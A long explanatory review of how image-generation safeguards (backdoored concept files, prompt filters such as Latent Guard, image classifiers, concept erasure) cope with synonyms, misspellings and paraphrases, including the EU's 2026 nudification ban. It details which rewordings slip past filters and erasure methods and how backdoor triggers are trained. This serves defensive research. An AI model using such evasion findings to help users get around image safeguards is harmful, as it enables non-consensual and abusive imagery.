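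Studies of image search show that CLIP encoders can be sensitive to synonyms. *Fine-tuning CLIP Text Encoders with Two-step Paraphrasing* (2024) compares two search queries that differ in a few words, such as "guy" for "man" and "tiny" for "small". CLIP returned different images for the two queries, while a version trained on paraphrases returned the same images for both. *PRSM* (2025) measures how similarly CLIP ranks a whole image collection for a query and its paraphrase. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, stayed below 0.04. This may be partly because synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing.

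These results probably overstate the problem for a block. A tiny shift in a vector can reorder thousands of similar images, but the block works as long as the model draws a teapot instead of a tower. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) also notes that CLIP's encoders do worse than BERT on tests of language understanding but link words strongly to visual features. This may help a block extend to synonyms, since "burning" and "fiery" describe things that look much the same.

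### Synonyms that are not on the list

Wu and colleagues tested synonyms on a pseudo-word with only one censored word. They looked for synonyms that were absent from training and had embeddings close to the censored word's. They ran prompts containing these synonyms through the text encoder, then measured the cosine similarity between the encoded synonym and the encoded censored word. Because the words were encoded as part of a prompt, the similarity reflects their meaning in that context.

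The results appear only as a graph with fitted curves. The similarities run from about 0.66 to 0.76, and the PSR axis runs from 86% to 100%. PSR rises with similarity, so the block is most reliable for the closest synonyms. If no point lies below the axis's 86% minimum, at most about one image in seven matched the prompt, even for the least similar words.

This is good evidence that the block spreads beyond the word it was trained on. However, Wu and colleagues tested only close synonyms, so the graph doesn't show whether the block reaches words with a similarity of 0.5. As with the moved words, they don't report the PSR of an ordinary pseudo-word, so part of the result may come from synonyms that the model draws badly even without the block.

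A second curve in the graph helps with this problem by showing how similar the generated images are to the target image, which indicates whether the backdoor was triggered. In the main test, this score was between 0.49 and 0.56 for ordinary pseudo-words and between 0.68 and 0.75 for protected ones. For the synonyms, it rises with cosine similarity, as PSR does. The closest synonyms therefore tend to produce something like the teapot, which a failure to draw fire would not explain by itself.

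Some synonyms close to the censored word are exceptions. They don't trigger the backdoor, yet the forbidden picture mostly fails to appear anyway. (Wu and colleagues write that the score for the target image stays "high" in these cases, but by their own definition it must be low if the backdoor has not triggered.) Wu and colleagues suggest that training not only links "on fire" to the teapot but also, as a side effect, makes S* combine less well with "on fire" and its neighbours. The model might then draw an ordinary tower and ignore the word for fire.

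If this is right, the effect depends on how close a word is to the censored one. The model draws the teapot for close words, and the subject without the forbidden feature for words somewhat further away. Both results protect the subject, but the second could also affect harmless requests. A user who asks for the tower with fireworks might get the tower without them. Wu and colleagues only hypothesise this side effect, and the model may simply draw the synonyms badly. Running the same prompts with an ordinary pseudo-word would show which explanation is correct.

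Their practical advice is to put as many synonyms as possible on the list, even though one word may be enough in some cases.

### One target image for each group of words

The words on a longer list may have little in common, so Wu and colleagues cluster them by the similarity of their embeddings and give each cluster its own target image. For example, "burning", "fire" and "fiery" might all produce a teapot, while "chaos" and words close to it produce an alarm clock.

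Within a group, the shared target gives the vector several examples of the same rule. If "burning" and "fiery" both produce the teapot, an unlisted word that lies between them probably will too. Using different targets across groups is meant to protect the subject's own picture. Wu and colleagues had already noticed in the 2023 preprint that backdoors compete with the subject during training, and that the pseudo-word combines much less well with harmless words when the triggers share a target. A likely reason is that when very different words all produce a teapot, the easiest rule to learn is "draw a teapot whenever anything is added".

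The later paper tests three groups on one pseudo-word for the Eiffel Tower:

| Words in the group include | PSR |
|---|---|
| burning, fire, fiery | 96% |
| rebell, kickup, chaos | 94% |
| doomed, ruined, catastrophic | 100% |

The preprint had reported 99% for three single words with separate targets. Covering whole groups thus costs little, if anything, in protection.

However, the table doesn't show that grouping makes the block more general. Wu and colleagues write that with grouping, a synonym can trigger the backdoor even if it isn't on the list, and they cite the synonym graph as proof. But that graph comes from the experiment with one censored word, where there was nothing to group. The three-group test doesn't single out unlisted words. Neither experiment shows whether "aflame" triggers the block more reliably when "burning", "fire" and "fiery" are all on the list.

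Wu and colleagues also don't report rates for a prompt with words from two groups, such as "a burning, catastrophic S*". The two words have different target images, so the model might draw either one or a mixture. Any of these would hide the tower, so the block would probably hold. But the two backdoors could instead weaken each other enough for the tower to reappear.

### How much a single vector can hold

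In the three-group test, the model mixed some of the target images. It drew an alarm clock and an elephant statue, which were meant to be separate targets, in the shape of the red teapot. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the pseudo-word, a vector of only 1,280 numbers in this experiment. When the vector can't store every detail of every picture, training produces something like an average.

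The squared error in the loss explains why a compromise wins. Suppose one number x had to serve two pictures, one of which needs x = 2 and the other x = 6. The total error is

(x − 2)² + (x − 6)²

This is 16 if x fits either picture perfectly, but only 8 if x = 4, which fits neither. Actual training is less restrictive because each target has its own trigger words, and the encoder's output differs between them. A vector with enough capacity could use these differences to keep the clock and the teapot separate, and the pictures blend where it doesn't.

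Misshapen targets still block the request, so the more serious drawback of a long list is its effect on harmless use. Wu and colleagues trained pseudo-words for Latent Diffusion with up to eight groups of 8 to 15 synonyms, for a maximum of 64 to 120 words. PSR stayed high, on a graph whose axis runs from 94% to 100%. But as the number of groups grew, harmless images looked less like the subject and matched their prompts less well. A creator who keeps adding words will therefore probably notice worse images of the tower before the block fails.

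The creator can increase the pseudo-word's capacity by using two or three vectors, which the user's software inserts next to each other in the prompt. In the same experiment, harmless images looked more like the subject with three vectors than with one, and matched the prompt almost equally well. Wu and colleagues recommend extra vectors for long lists of blocked words. When they left out one of three vectors at a time, the resulting target images suggested that the first held mainly shape, the second colour and texture, and the third the background.

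Gal and colleagues, however, found no benefit from extra vectors for ordinary pseudo-words, which represent one subject with no block in place. They compared one, two and three vectors, and a single vector reproduced the subject about as well as several and combined considerably better with other words. The results are compatible if extra vectors help only when there is more to store, as there is with eight target images.

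It is less certain that a lack of storage capacity causes the blending. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) trained input vectors from which language models could reproduce long texts. Llama-3.2-1B recovered 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector, and capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. The Llama models use vectors of 2,048 numbers or more, which are larger than a pseudo-word, but not vastly larger. Such a vector can evidently hold a lot of text when it is used only for storage. A pseudo-word also has to combine with ordinary words, and it works through a different encoder and an image network, so the comparison is loose.

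The blending may also come from too little training. The roughly 50,000 backdoor examples are split equally among eight groups, or about 6,250 per group. If the software draws all words equally often, each of 120 words appears about 420 times. Grouping partly offsets this because all the words in a group help teach the same picture. Training for longer with the same number of vectors would show whether the cause is too few vectors or too little training.

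### Misspellings

Wu and colleagues tested eight misspellings of four censored words on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with only the correct spellings on the list. The PSR was between 89% and 95%. In every case, the images were more similar to the target image than to the subject, so the misspellings usually triggered the backdoor.

Wu and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that the tokenizer, which splits the prompt into tokens, corrects the misspelling. This is unlikely, because a tokenizer only breaks an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces in its vocabulary, and they report that the misspelled words were tokenized differently from the correct ones. The second explanation, that the vectors for the misspelled words remain close to those for the correct ones, with cosine similarities around 0.9, is more convincing. CLIP was trained on captions that people wrote, typos included, so its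 encoder may have learned what common misspellings mean.

The similarities are higher than in the synonym test, but the PSRs are no better. The two tests may not be comparable, since they use different words and possibly different image models, and Wu and colleagues describe the similarity measures differently. The synonym graph is therefore not a reliable general rule for converting a similarity into a PSR.

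Wu and colleagues also tried to break the block with altered vectors, further training and automatic searches for substitute words. Generally, either the block held or the images no longer showed the protected subject properly.

### Using meaning as the trigger

In 2023 and again in 2025, Wu and colleagues proposed as future work replacing the word list with a description of a whole field of meaning, such as sexually explicit words. They think this is feasible because the embeddings of synonyms tend to form clusters.

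*Buster* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is similar, but puts the backdoor in the text encoder instead of a concept file. It trains the encoder so that its output for a harmful prompt resembles the original encoder's output for "A photo of a cute cat", while harmless prompts keep their usual output. The training data includes pairs of prompts with similar words but opposite intentions. For example, a request for a sign prohibiting "naked running" should still produce a sign. These pairs teach the encoder to respond to the meaning of the whole sentence, which a list of words cannot capture.

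To test rephrasing, Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT write five variants of each prompt in a collection of offensive forum posts. An automatic classifier flagged 21.1% of the images from the harmful variants as inappropriate when the model used the ordinary encoder, and none when it used the trained encoder. A separate nudity detector flagged 9.6% with the ordinary encoder and 1.2% with the trained one. The variants closely resembled the original prompts, and most of the collection had served as training data, so the test mainly covers close rewordings of prompts used in training.

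Variants without explicit content still worked, but their images matched the prompts slightly less well than before (the score fell from 19.5 to 18.0). For the harmful variants, the score fell from 20.1 to 14.1.

An encoder has far more adjustable numbers than a pseudo-word, which probably makes it easier to separate meanings this finely. But the creator of a concept file can't use this method, because the user supplies the encoder.

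### Does remote wording defeat itself?

No list covers every description of a forbidden picture. Wu and colleagues respond that the more roundabout a phrase has to be to escape the block, the harder it is to get a harmful picture with it. If this were always true, the gaps in the list would matter little.

The idea is plausible for single words, since a word that is far from "on fire" in meaning will usually not make the model draw a fire, with or without a block. But the synonym graph that Wu and colleagues cite as evidence doesn't establish this. PSR also counts ordinary failures as successes, so if remote words failed on their own, PSR should stop falling at some distance and start to rise again. Within the range they tested, PSR generally falls as the words become less similar, which means more images match their prompts. The turning point may lie below a similarity of 0.66, but they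 show no results there.

A falling PSR also does not prove that the forbidden images return. The judges decided whether each image matched its prompt, and when the prompt uses a word far from the blocked one, a matching image may be harmless. The graph is therefore weak evidence for or against the claim.

Users who describe a scene pose a more basic problem for the block than users who look for a substitute word. The starry night prompt that brought back Van Gogh's style got past a different kind of block, but it shows that a prompt can produce the picture with wording far from the blocked term. An image model learns from captions that describe the same sight in many ways, and a user can describe what a fire looks like without using a word close to "fire".

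Researchers could test the claim by trying the same roundabout prompts with an ordinary pseudo-word and a protected one. Of the prompts that produce the forbidden picture with the ordinary pseudo-word, they would count how many also produce it with the protected one. Without that count, the evidence supports Wu and colleagues' more cautious conclusion that the block makes unsafe pictures much harder to produce, but perhaps not impossible.

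## Do filters that check the prompt cope better with rephrasing?

The operator of an online service receives each prompt before the model generates an image, whereas the creator of a concept file never sees other people's prompts. The simplest filter rejects any prompt that contains a word on a list. It catches the word anywhere in the prompt but misses synonyms that aren't on the list.

Some filters match a listed word even inside longer words, so "murder" also catches "murdered" and "murderer". This handles different endings but not synonyms, and it can block harmless prompts. For example, a filter that lists "naked" would block "a path that snaked through the hills".

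*Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a blocklist of 145 harmful concepts handles synonyms, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. The list classified 89.5% of all prompts correctly when the harmful ones contained listed words, but only 48.2% after a language model replaced those words with synonyms. Accepting every prompt would have scored 50%. The list did slightly worse because it let most of the synonyms through and also rejected some harmless prompts.

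### Comparing meanings instead of letters

An operator could compare the meaning of the prompt with the meaning of each listed word. Liu and colleagues tried a simple version of this with CLIP's vectors, rejecting a prompt if it was similar enough to a word on the list. This filter classified only 57.2% of the same synonym test correctly, probably because the other words in a prompt lower its similarity to the listed word. The vectors for "a man gets murdered" represent a man as well as a murder, so the prompt is less similar to "murder" alone.

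Their own filter, Latent Guard, adds a small network to the image model's text encoder to reduce this problem. They call it the Embedding Mapping Layer. To check the prompt "a man gets murdered" against the concept "murder", the software goes through these steps:

1. The text encoder turns the concept and the prompt into vectors, one for each token.
2. The mapping layer gives every token of the prompt a weight according to how relevant it is to "murder". After training, "murdered" should get a large weight, and "a", "man" and "gets" small ones.
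3. The layer combines the prompt's vectors using these weights. The result is a single vector h_p, which represents the prompt as it relates to this concept.
4. A separate part of the layer turns the concept into a vector h_c of the same length.
5. The software compares h_p with h_c.

The layer calculates the weights with the same attention formula as the text encoder, but without a causal mask and with the matrix Q coming from the concept instead of the prompt. The matrix K still comes from the prompt, so each score in QKᵀ measures how well a prompt token fits the concept. The weights are then applied to the vectors in V, which also come from the prompt. The layer does this 16 times in parallel with different parameters and merges the results. It has about 1.3 million parameters, compared with 63 million in the CLIP text encoder, which stays unchanged.

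Because Q depends on the concept, the same prompt gets a different h_p for each concept on the list. With the concept "alcoholic", the layer would search "a man gets murdered" for different tokens and should find nothing relevant.

### Training on near-identical pairs

Liu and colleagues trained the layer contrastively, to move a concept's vector close to that of a harmful prompt containing the concept and away from the vectors of other prompts. They first had a language model, Mixtral 8x7B, write a harmful prompt for each concept, then remove the harmful part and leave the rest alone, so that "a man gets murdered" became "a man gets kissed".

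Each training step uses 64 concepts, each with its own harmful prompt and a harmless version of it. For "murder", the software should bring h_c closer to the vector of "a man gets murdered" than to the vectors of the other 127 prompts, which are the 63 harmful prompts for other concepts and all 64 harmless ones. The full training runs for 1,000 steps and takes about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

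The harmless twin keeps the layer from learning a shortcut. If every murder prompt in the data mentioned a man and no other prompt did, the layer could learn to react to "man". Reacting to "man" can't distinguish the murder prompt from its twin about a man being kissed, because the two sentences differ only in the concept. Zhao and colleagues used a similar idea when they trained their text encoder on prompts with similar words and opposite intentions.

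Liu and colleagues tested how much the harmless prompts contribute by training the layer without them. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the filter gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For concepts used in training, the AUC fell from 0.985 to 0.922 on prompts with the listed word and from 0.914 to 0.607 on prompts with synonyms. A filter trained without the harmless prompts thus still detects the listed word fairly well but loses most of its ability to detect synonyms, a decline that an operator would miss by testing only the original wording.

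### The threshold rule

To decide whether to accept a prompt, the software calculates the cosine distance D, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, for each concept on the list. It accepts the prompt if

D(h_c, h_p) ≥ γ for every concept c on the list

where γ is a threshold the operator chooses. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the list contains "murder", "alcoholic" and "fascism". If the distances for a prompt are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, the software rejects it, because one distance below the threshold is enough.

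With a fixed threshold, adding a concept can only increase the number of rejections. The operator can add one without retraining the layer, because the software only has to calculate the new concept's vector. Liu and colleagues give the example of a new US president, whose name an operator may want to block after an election. A word list is just as easy to extend, but a single concept should also cover its synonyms.

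### Results on synonyms

To test the filter, Liu and colleagues created CoPro, a dataset of 723 harmful concepts and 226,104 prompts. The total matches four versions of 56,526 prompts: one with the harmful concept, one made harmless, one with a synonym, and one where a search algorithm replaced the concept with text that has almost the same effect on the encoder. The last kind is deliberate tampering rather than ordinary rephrasing, but it shows how far the wording can move from the original while the filter still reacts.

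Latent Guard used 578 concepts for both training and testing and kept 145 for testing only. Its layer was trained only on prompts that name the concept and their harmless counterparts, so the training included no synonyms. This table gives the share of prompts that each filter classified correctly. "Seen" and "unseen" refer to whether a concept was used in Latent Guard's training.

| Filter | Listed word, seen | Synonym, seen | Adversarial, seen | Listed word, unseen | Synonym, unseen | Adversarial, unseen |
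|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 80.5% | 54.9% | 58.7% | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| CLIP similarity | 62.8% | 55.7% | 50.4% | 67.2% | 57.2% | 53.3% |
| BERT similarity | 63.2% | 54.9% | 50.9% | 73.9% | 59.4% | 51.2% |
| Language model | 74.7% | 76.4% | 86.7% | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% | 82.9% | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

Latent Guard loses only about four percentage points when synonyms replace the listed words, and it does almost equally well on concepts that were absent from training. For that test, the researchers put the 145 new concepts on the list, so the result shows that an operator can add a concept later and get its synonyms covered too. The test did not measure whether the filter finds harmful concepts that nobody has listed.

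When the prompts contained listed words, the word list did better with 145 concepts than with 578, probably because a longer list matches more harmless prompts by accident. But the longer list did slightly better on synonyms, because some of them were on it as separate entries.

Accuracy combines two kinds of error, but the design of the test makes it possible to partly separate them. Let T be the share of harmful prompts the filter rejects and F the share of harmless prompts it accepts. The two groups are equally large, so

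accuracy = (T + F) / 2

The listed-word and synonym tests use the same harmless prompts and the same threshold, so a filter wrongly blocks the same share of harmless prompts in both. Any change in accuracy must therefore come from the share of harmful prompts it catches, which changes by twice as much. For the unseen concepts, the word list's accuracy fell by 41.3 points, so the share of harmful prompts it caught fell by 82.6 points. Latent Guard's share fell by 8.6 points.

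Since neither T nor F can be more than 100%, the figures also imply that Latent Guard caught between 65% and 91% of the synonym prompts for unseen concepts, while the word list caught at most 17%. This is a large improvement, but a determined user would still find a synonym that gets through, probably within a few tries.

These percentages aren't comparable with the protection success rates for Wu and colleagues' backdoor, because those rates are based on finished images and a filter's accuracy is based on prompts. If a synonym gets past the filter but the model fails to draw what the synonym means, the filter has made an error even though no harmful image was produced.

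### How far these results carry

The synonym test is easier than real use in some ways. The same language model wrote the training and test prompts, so they probably resemble each other in style. Each synonym prompt also differs from the original mainly in one word or phrase. A user can describe the scene without naming the concept, as in the starry night example, and CoPro has no separate test for that.

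Its labels are also debatable, because a prompt counts as harmful if it was written around a concept on the list. One printed example, for the concept "alcoholic", describes a woman slumped in a chair with an empty bottle. Many services would allow that picture. A filter that sensibly judges the likely image could therefore score lower on such prompts than one that matches concepts.

Liu and colleagues also tested Latent Guard on two existing collections of prompts. It classified 79.4% of the prompts correctly on Unsafe Diffusion and 70.1% on I2P++, which combines harmful prompts with ordinary picture captions. The word list scored 47.2% and 48.5%. Latent Guard's figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers adjusted its threshold separately for each collection, which an operator can't do for prompts that haven't arrived yet. It still scored lower than on CoPro, so recognizing a synonym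 of a listed concept is apparently easier than recognizing whatever harmful requests people write.

Accuracy depends heavily on the length of the concept list. Using only half of the 578 concepts lowered accuracy on Unsafe Diffusion from 79.4% to 60.0%, and using a tenth lowered it to 54.8%. A concept vector therefore covers closely related words but not a whole subject area, so the operator still has to think of the concepts, though not every word for them.

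Liu and colleagues also generated an image for each prompt in Unsafe Diffusion, replaced the images of rejected prompts with blanks, and ran two automatic detectors on the results. The detectors classified 31.5% of the images as inappropriate with the word list and 2.9% with Latent Guard. That is a much better result for Latent Guard than its accuracy of 79.4% would suggest. Either most of its errors were harmless prompts it rejected, or the harmful prompts it missed rarely produced an inappropriate image. The measure can't distinguish between these explanations, and a filter that rejected every prompt would get the best possible score, 0%.

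### Language models as judges

An operator can ask a language model whether a prompt is safe instead of comparing the prompt with a list, which leaves no particular wording for a user to avoid. The model in Liu and colleagues' comparison received instructions but no list. It did slightly better on synonyms than on the original words (75.7% versus 74.6% for unseen concepts), and it was the only filter in the table that ordinary rewording barely affected.

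The judge was still less accurate than Latent Guard on both. Part of the gap may come from the labels, since the judge didn't know which concepts the researchers had declared harmful. The judge was also a 7-billion-parameter model, tiny by 2026 standards, and its makers had removed its tendency to refuse requests. A current model would probably do better. The speed comparison is more reliable. The judge took 383 milliseconds per prompt, and Latent Guard took about one millisecond with 578 concepts.

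It scored highest on the adversarial prompts, with 86.7% for seen concepts and 86.2% for unseen ones. These prompts are designed to deceive the image model's text encoder, but the judge is a different network, so they may not deceive it. Text produced by a search algorithm may also look suspicious to a language model.

Newer studies test filters under more varied conditions. *Not Safe for All* (2026) examines whether safety measures treat dialects differently from standard American English, using pairs of prompts with the same content in both. This is rephrasing by people who have no intention of evading anything. The audit covers three filters that work in different ways:

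- NSFW-T, an open-source classifier, gives each prompt one score and rejects it above 0.5.
- Latent Guard compares the prompt with listed concepts.
- OpenAI's moderation service calculates separate scores for a range of harms.

This paired design suits the question of generality because if a filter accepts one prompt of a pair and rejects the other, the difference must come from the wording. For safety measures that act during image generation, *Not Safe for All* also starts both images from identical noise, so that random variation doesn't cause a difference between them.

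*InGuard* (2026) compares two complete safety systems on five recent image models with downloadable weights, including Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-klein-base-9B. The conventional system uses one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the finished image. The other system works inside the model. It classifies the text encoder's output instead of the raw prompt, weakens harmful directions in that output, and checks the image while it is being generated. The paper measures how often each system ensures safety and how often it interferes with harmless requests.

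*InGuard* grades its 10,000 test prompts from 0 to 5 for pornography and gore and from 0 to 7 for intellectual property, instead of labeling them safe or unsafe. Grades are useful for studying rephrasing because a synonym often changes the strength of a request as well as its wording. But because of the grades, a score on this test can't be compared directly with Latent Guard's 82% on CoPro. To find out whether the newer filters generalize better, researchers would have to run them on the same original and reworded prompts.

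### Checking the finished image

An operator can avoid much of the problem by checking the picture instead of the prompt. An image classifier receives only pixels, so if "a naked S*" and an elaborate description without the word produce the same picture, it gives the same result for both. It would also catch a forbidden picture that the user never asked for.

The wording still has an indirect effect, because it determines how often the model produces the forbidden picture. Suppose a direct prompt produces it 80% of the time and a roundabout prompt 30% of the time, and the classifier misses 5% of such pictures. Then the forbidden picture gets through in 4% of attempts with the direct prompt (0.80 × 0.05) and 1.5% with the roundabout one. In this example the roundabout prompt works less often than the direct one, whereas a word list would block the direct prompt and let the roundabout one through.

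This assumes that the classifier misses the same share of pictures in both cases. But a prompt can also change the style of the picture, and a classifier trained on photographs may be worse at recognizing the same content in a pencil drawing. The wording can therefore affect an image check only indirectly, by changing what the picture looks like.

A filter that checks the image can miss a small or half-hidden detail, or mistake a marble statue for a naked person. It also finds only what its makers trained it to find. In Zhao and colleagues' test of rephrased prompts, a general classifier flagged about twice as many of the ordinary model's images as a nudity detector did. Neither is necessarily wrong, since they look for different things. A nudity detector would pass every picture of a burning Eiffel Tower, so an operator who wants to block that combination needs a classifier that can recognize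 it.

No classifier can determine from an image alone whether the person shown agreed to be depicted nude. Detecting whether that person is real requires more than a general nudity detector.

Image checks also take more computing time than prompt filters, because the model has to generate the picture first. Liu and colleagues give this as an advantage of their filter, because rejecting a prompt avoids the seconds Stable Diffusion takes to generate a picture. *InGuard* compromises with a detector inside the model that checks the compressed picture at an intermediate step, so the software can stop before the picture is finished.

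Operators can use both kinds of check, so that each can catch requests the other misses. If a prompt filter misses 20% of reworded requests and an image check misses 10% of the resulting pictures, about 2% get past both, provided the errors are independent. They may not be, because a mildly worded request for a borderline picture is difficult for both checks. Using both also wrongly blocks more harmless requests than using either alone.

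### What public services do

Companies have disclosed little about their filters. According to Liu and colleagues (2024), the image services Midjourney and Leonardo.ai appeared to use word lists. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 combined word lists, language-model processing and image classification. The diffusers library, a popular software package for running image models, used only a classifier on the finished images. Of these, DALL·E 3's combination was, in theory, the best suited to handling rephrased prompts.

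Image editing makes the task harder for a prompt filter. The user uploads a photograph and describes a change, so the text need not mention who or what the picture shows. The same instruction to change someone's clothes may be harmless if the photograph shows a fashion shop's own clothing model and abusive if it shows a classmate. A filter that checks only the text can't tell these cases apart.

Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* describes a wave of sexualized fake images of women and girls after Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, gained picture editing in late December 2025. The Record reports that Grok generated millions of intimate images without consent and that the European Commission opened a formal investigation in January 2026. X announced new limits on the image tool after the backlash, according to Attack of the Fanboy's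 *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December*. The announcement doesn't establish how well the limits hold when a request is reworded, which would take a test with the same photograph and several differently worded requests for the same change.

### The EU's rule on intimate images

The scandal influenced European law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to its AI Act. One concerns AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. The other concerns child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

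The rule defines the prohibited material by what it shows, and no list of words or prompts plays a part in the definition. For a provider, which is the party that puts a system on the market, the prohibition applies in either of two cases:

- The system's intended purpose is to generate such material.
- The provider could reasonably foresee that users can obtain such material repeatedly without major technical changes to the system, but has not put reasonable, adequate safeguards in place that reliably prevent this and correct misuse.

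The second case is relevant to general image services. The law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) concludes that being able to generate such images isn't enough for a violation, and that in practice it depends on whether the safeguards are adequate and whether the provider can show that they are. The firm expects that a provider who relies only on terms of use would find this difficult.

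The law's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain how to understand it, list possible safeguards, including prompt guardrails, filters that classify content, cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. A provider may choose among them, but the measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The measures must also account for "reasonably foreseeable circumvention of the preventive measures without significant technical modification".

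Rewording a prompt fits that description well, since it requires no technical modification. A provider whose only safeguard is a word list would probably fail the test, because anyone can foresee that users will try synonyms. The law therefore requires something close to generality for this kind of material, although it doesn't use the term.

It is less clear how general the safeguard must be, because the European Union sets no success rate in these provisions. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the outcome, while the recital also accepts those that sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A filter that caught nine out of ten reworded requests might satisfy the recital's wording, but someone who sent a hundred would still get about ten past it. The standard is also tied to the state of the art, so a filter that is adequate today may become inadequate when better ones are available.

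Because the prohibition is defined by results, it favours checks on the finished image, but these can't settle every legal question. An image doesn't show whether the person consented, and the person must also be identifiable. The definition of an intimate image is also precise, as the recital excludes partly nude images that show no intimate parts. Fake pictures of a politician in lingerie, like those of Italy's prime minister mentioned in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026), may therefore fall outside the prohibition. A provider that blocks all such pictures goes further than the law requires.

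The rule also treats services and published models differently. For a provider that keeps control of its system, for example by offering it through a website, the recital mentions monitoring and reporting misuse. If people get around the safeguards, the provider must fix those safeguards as far as is reasonable given its method of release. The recital lists open-source release as one such method.

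Users also break the rule if they deploy a system to create the prohibited material, regardless of how they word the prompt or how well the provider's filter works. Accidental results are exempt.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the prohibitions, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. In June 2026, Soares reported that many national authorities still lacked the legal powers to enforce them. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the prohibitions apply and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

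## Does removing the concept from the model's weights cope better?

A filter leaves the model able to draw the forbidden picture, so the protection depends entirely on recognizing the request. Concept erasure tries to remove the ability itself. If a model could no longer draw an airplane, it wouldn't matter whether the user asked for an airplane, a jetliner or a metal tube with wings. In practice, most methods change how the model responds to certain text but leave much of its ability to draw the concept intact, so whether the concept is blocked still depends on the wording of the prompt.

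### Training the model to avoid a phrase

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the 2023 method by Gandikota and colleagues, trains the image network against an unchanged copy of itself. The copy estimates the noise in an unfinished picture twice, once with a forbidden phrase such as "airplane" as the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The difference between the two estimates shows which way the phrase steers the picture. Training then makes the network steer the opposite way:

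D_new(zₜ, t, c) → D(zₜ, t, ∅) − η · (D(zₜ, t, c) − D(zₜ, t, ∅))

- D_new is the network in training, and D is the unchanged copy.
- zₜ is the compressed picture with noise of level t.
- c is the text encoder's output for the forbidden phrase, and ∅ is its output for an empty prompt.
- η sets how far the network should steer away from the concept.
- The arrow means that training moves the left side towards the right side.

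Suppose the copy estimates one noise value as 0.5 with an empty prompt and 0.7 with "airplane". If η is 1, the training target is 0.3, so the word now pushes the picture away from airplanes as strongly as it used to push towards them.

The formula contains only one phrase, so training doesn't cover prompts such as "a jetliner above the clouds", which may still produce an airplane. Gandikota and colleagues found the same weakness in reverse. After they erased the Eiffel Tower using descriptions of it, prompts that named the tower often still produced it.

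### Editing the layers where text steers the image

Text reaches the image network through its cross-attention layers. These layers use the same attention formula as the text encoder, except that Q comes from the unfinished picture while K and V come from the prompt (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *LoRAShield*). Each patch of the picture receives a weighted average of the vectors in V, with the largest weights on the words that best match that patch.

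The layer computes K and V by multiplying the encoder's output for each token by fixed matrices. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a 2024 method, replaces these matrices with new ones calculated in one step from a formula, so it needs no training. The new matrices should give the same result for the "airplane" vector as the old ones gave for some harmless text, while keeping the results for a list of other words unchanged.

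A simplified version shows how far such an edit reaches. Let W be one of the matrices, c the vector for "airplane" and v the result that the defender wants instead of Wc. The smallest change to W that achieves this is

W_new = W + (v − Wc) cᵀ / (c · c)

For another prompt vector p of the same length as c, the result shifts by

cos(c, p) · (v − Wc)

A paraphrase whose vector has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to "airplane" therefore gets 60% of the correction. The old signal that remains may be enough for the model to draw an airplane. UCE's formula also has to limit changes to other words, so its real edits spread less evenly, but they are still calculated from the vectors of the listed phrases.

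Two later methods try to block more of the ways a prompt can still produce the concept. Lu and colleagues had found with the puppy that the other words in a prompt can carry the concept, so their method, MACE, first edits the matrices to prevent this. It then trains a small correction for each concept and merges the corrections into the model. Receler adds small modules to the image network. During training, it searches for prompts that still produce the concept and trains the modules to block those as well.

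To test the generality of MACE, Lu and colleagues put synonyms of the erased object's name into the template "a photo of the ..." and had CLIP classify the images. The fewer images CLIP classified as the erased object, the more general they considered the erasure. This tests replacement words well, but the rest of the prompt stays as short and plain as it was with the original name.

### When the prompt describes the object

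Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful comparison in *Semantic Surgery*. They used several methods to erase ten common objects and animals from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and then requested each erased object in two ways. The simple prompts followed the template "A photo of {class}". The paraphrases, which ChatGPT had written for the Receler study, were fuller descriptions that could omit the object's name, such as "A sleek jetliner soaring through clear skies" for an airplane.

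An automatic detector checked whether the object was in each image. The resulting figures must be the share of images that still show the object, although Xiong and colleagues describe them as percentages of successful erasures. The unedited model scores 99.1%, the table marks lower values as better, and the formula for the overall score subtracts the figures from 100.

| Method | Simple prompts | Paraphrases |
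|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.1% | 87.2% |
| ESD, cross-attention layers only | 22.2% | 63.2% |
| ESD, other layers | 12.5% | 39.4% |
| Ablating Concepts | 3.3% | 47.6% |
| UCE | 2.3% | 28.2% |
| MACE | 0.4% | 13.8% |
| Receler | 2.5% | 10.0% |
| Semantic Surgery | 1.5% | 2.0% |

With every method, the erased object appears more often in images from paraphrases than in images from simple prompts, although the unedited model draws it less often from paraphrases. MACE does best on simple prompts, where one image in 250 still shows the object, but with paraphrases about one in seven does. The contrast is clearest for Ablating Concepts, a 2023 method that trains the model to draw something else in place of the concept. After it erased "bird", no images from simple prompts contained a bird, but 82% of those from paraphrases did.

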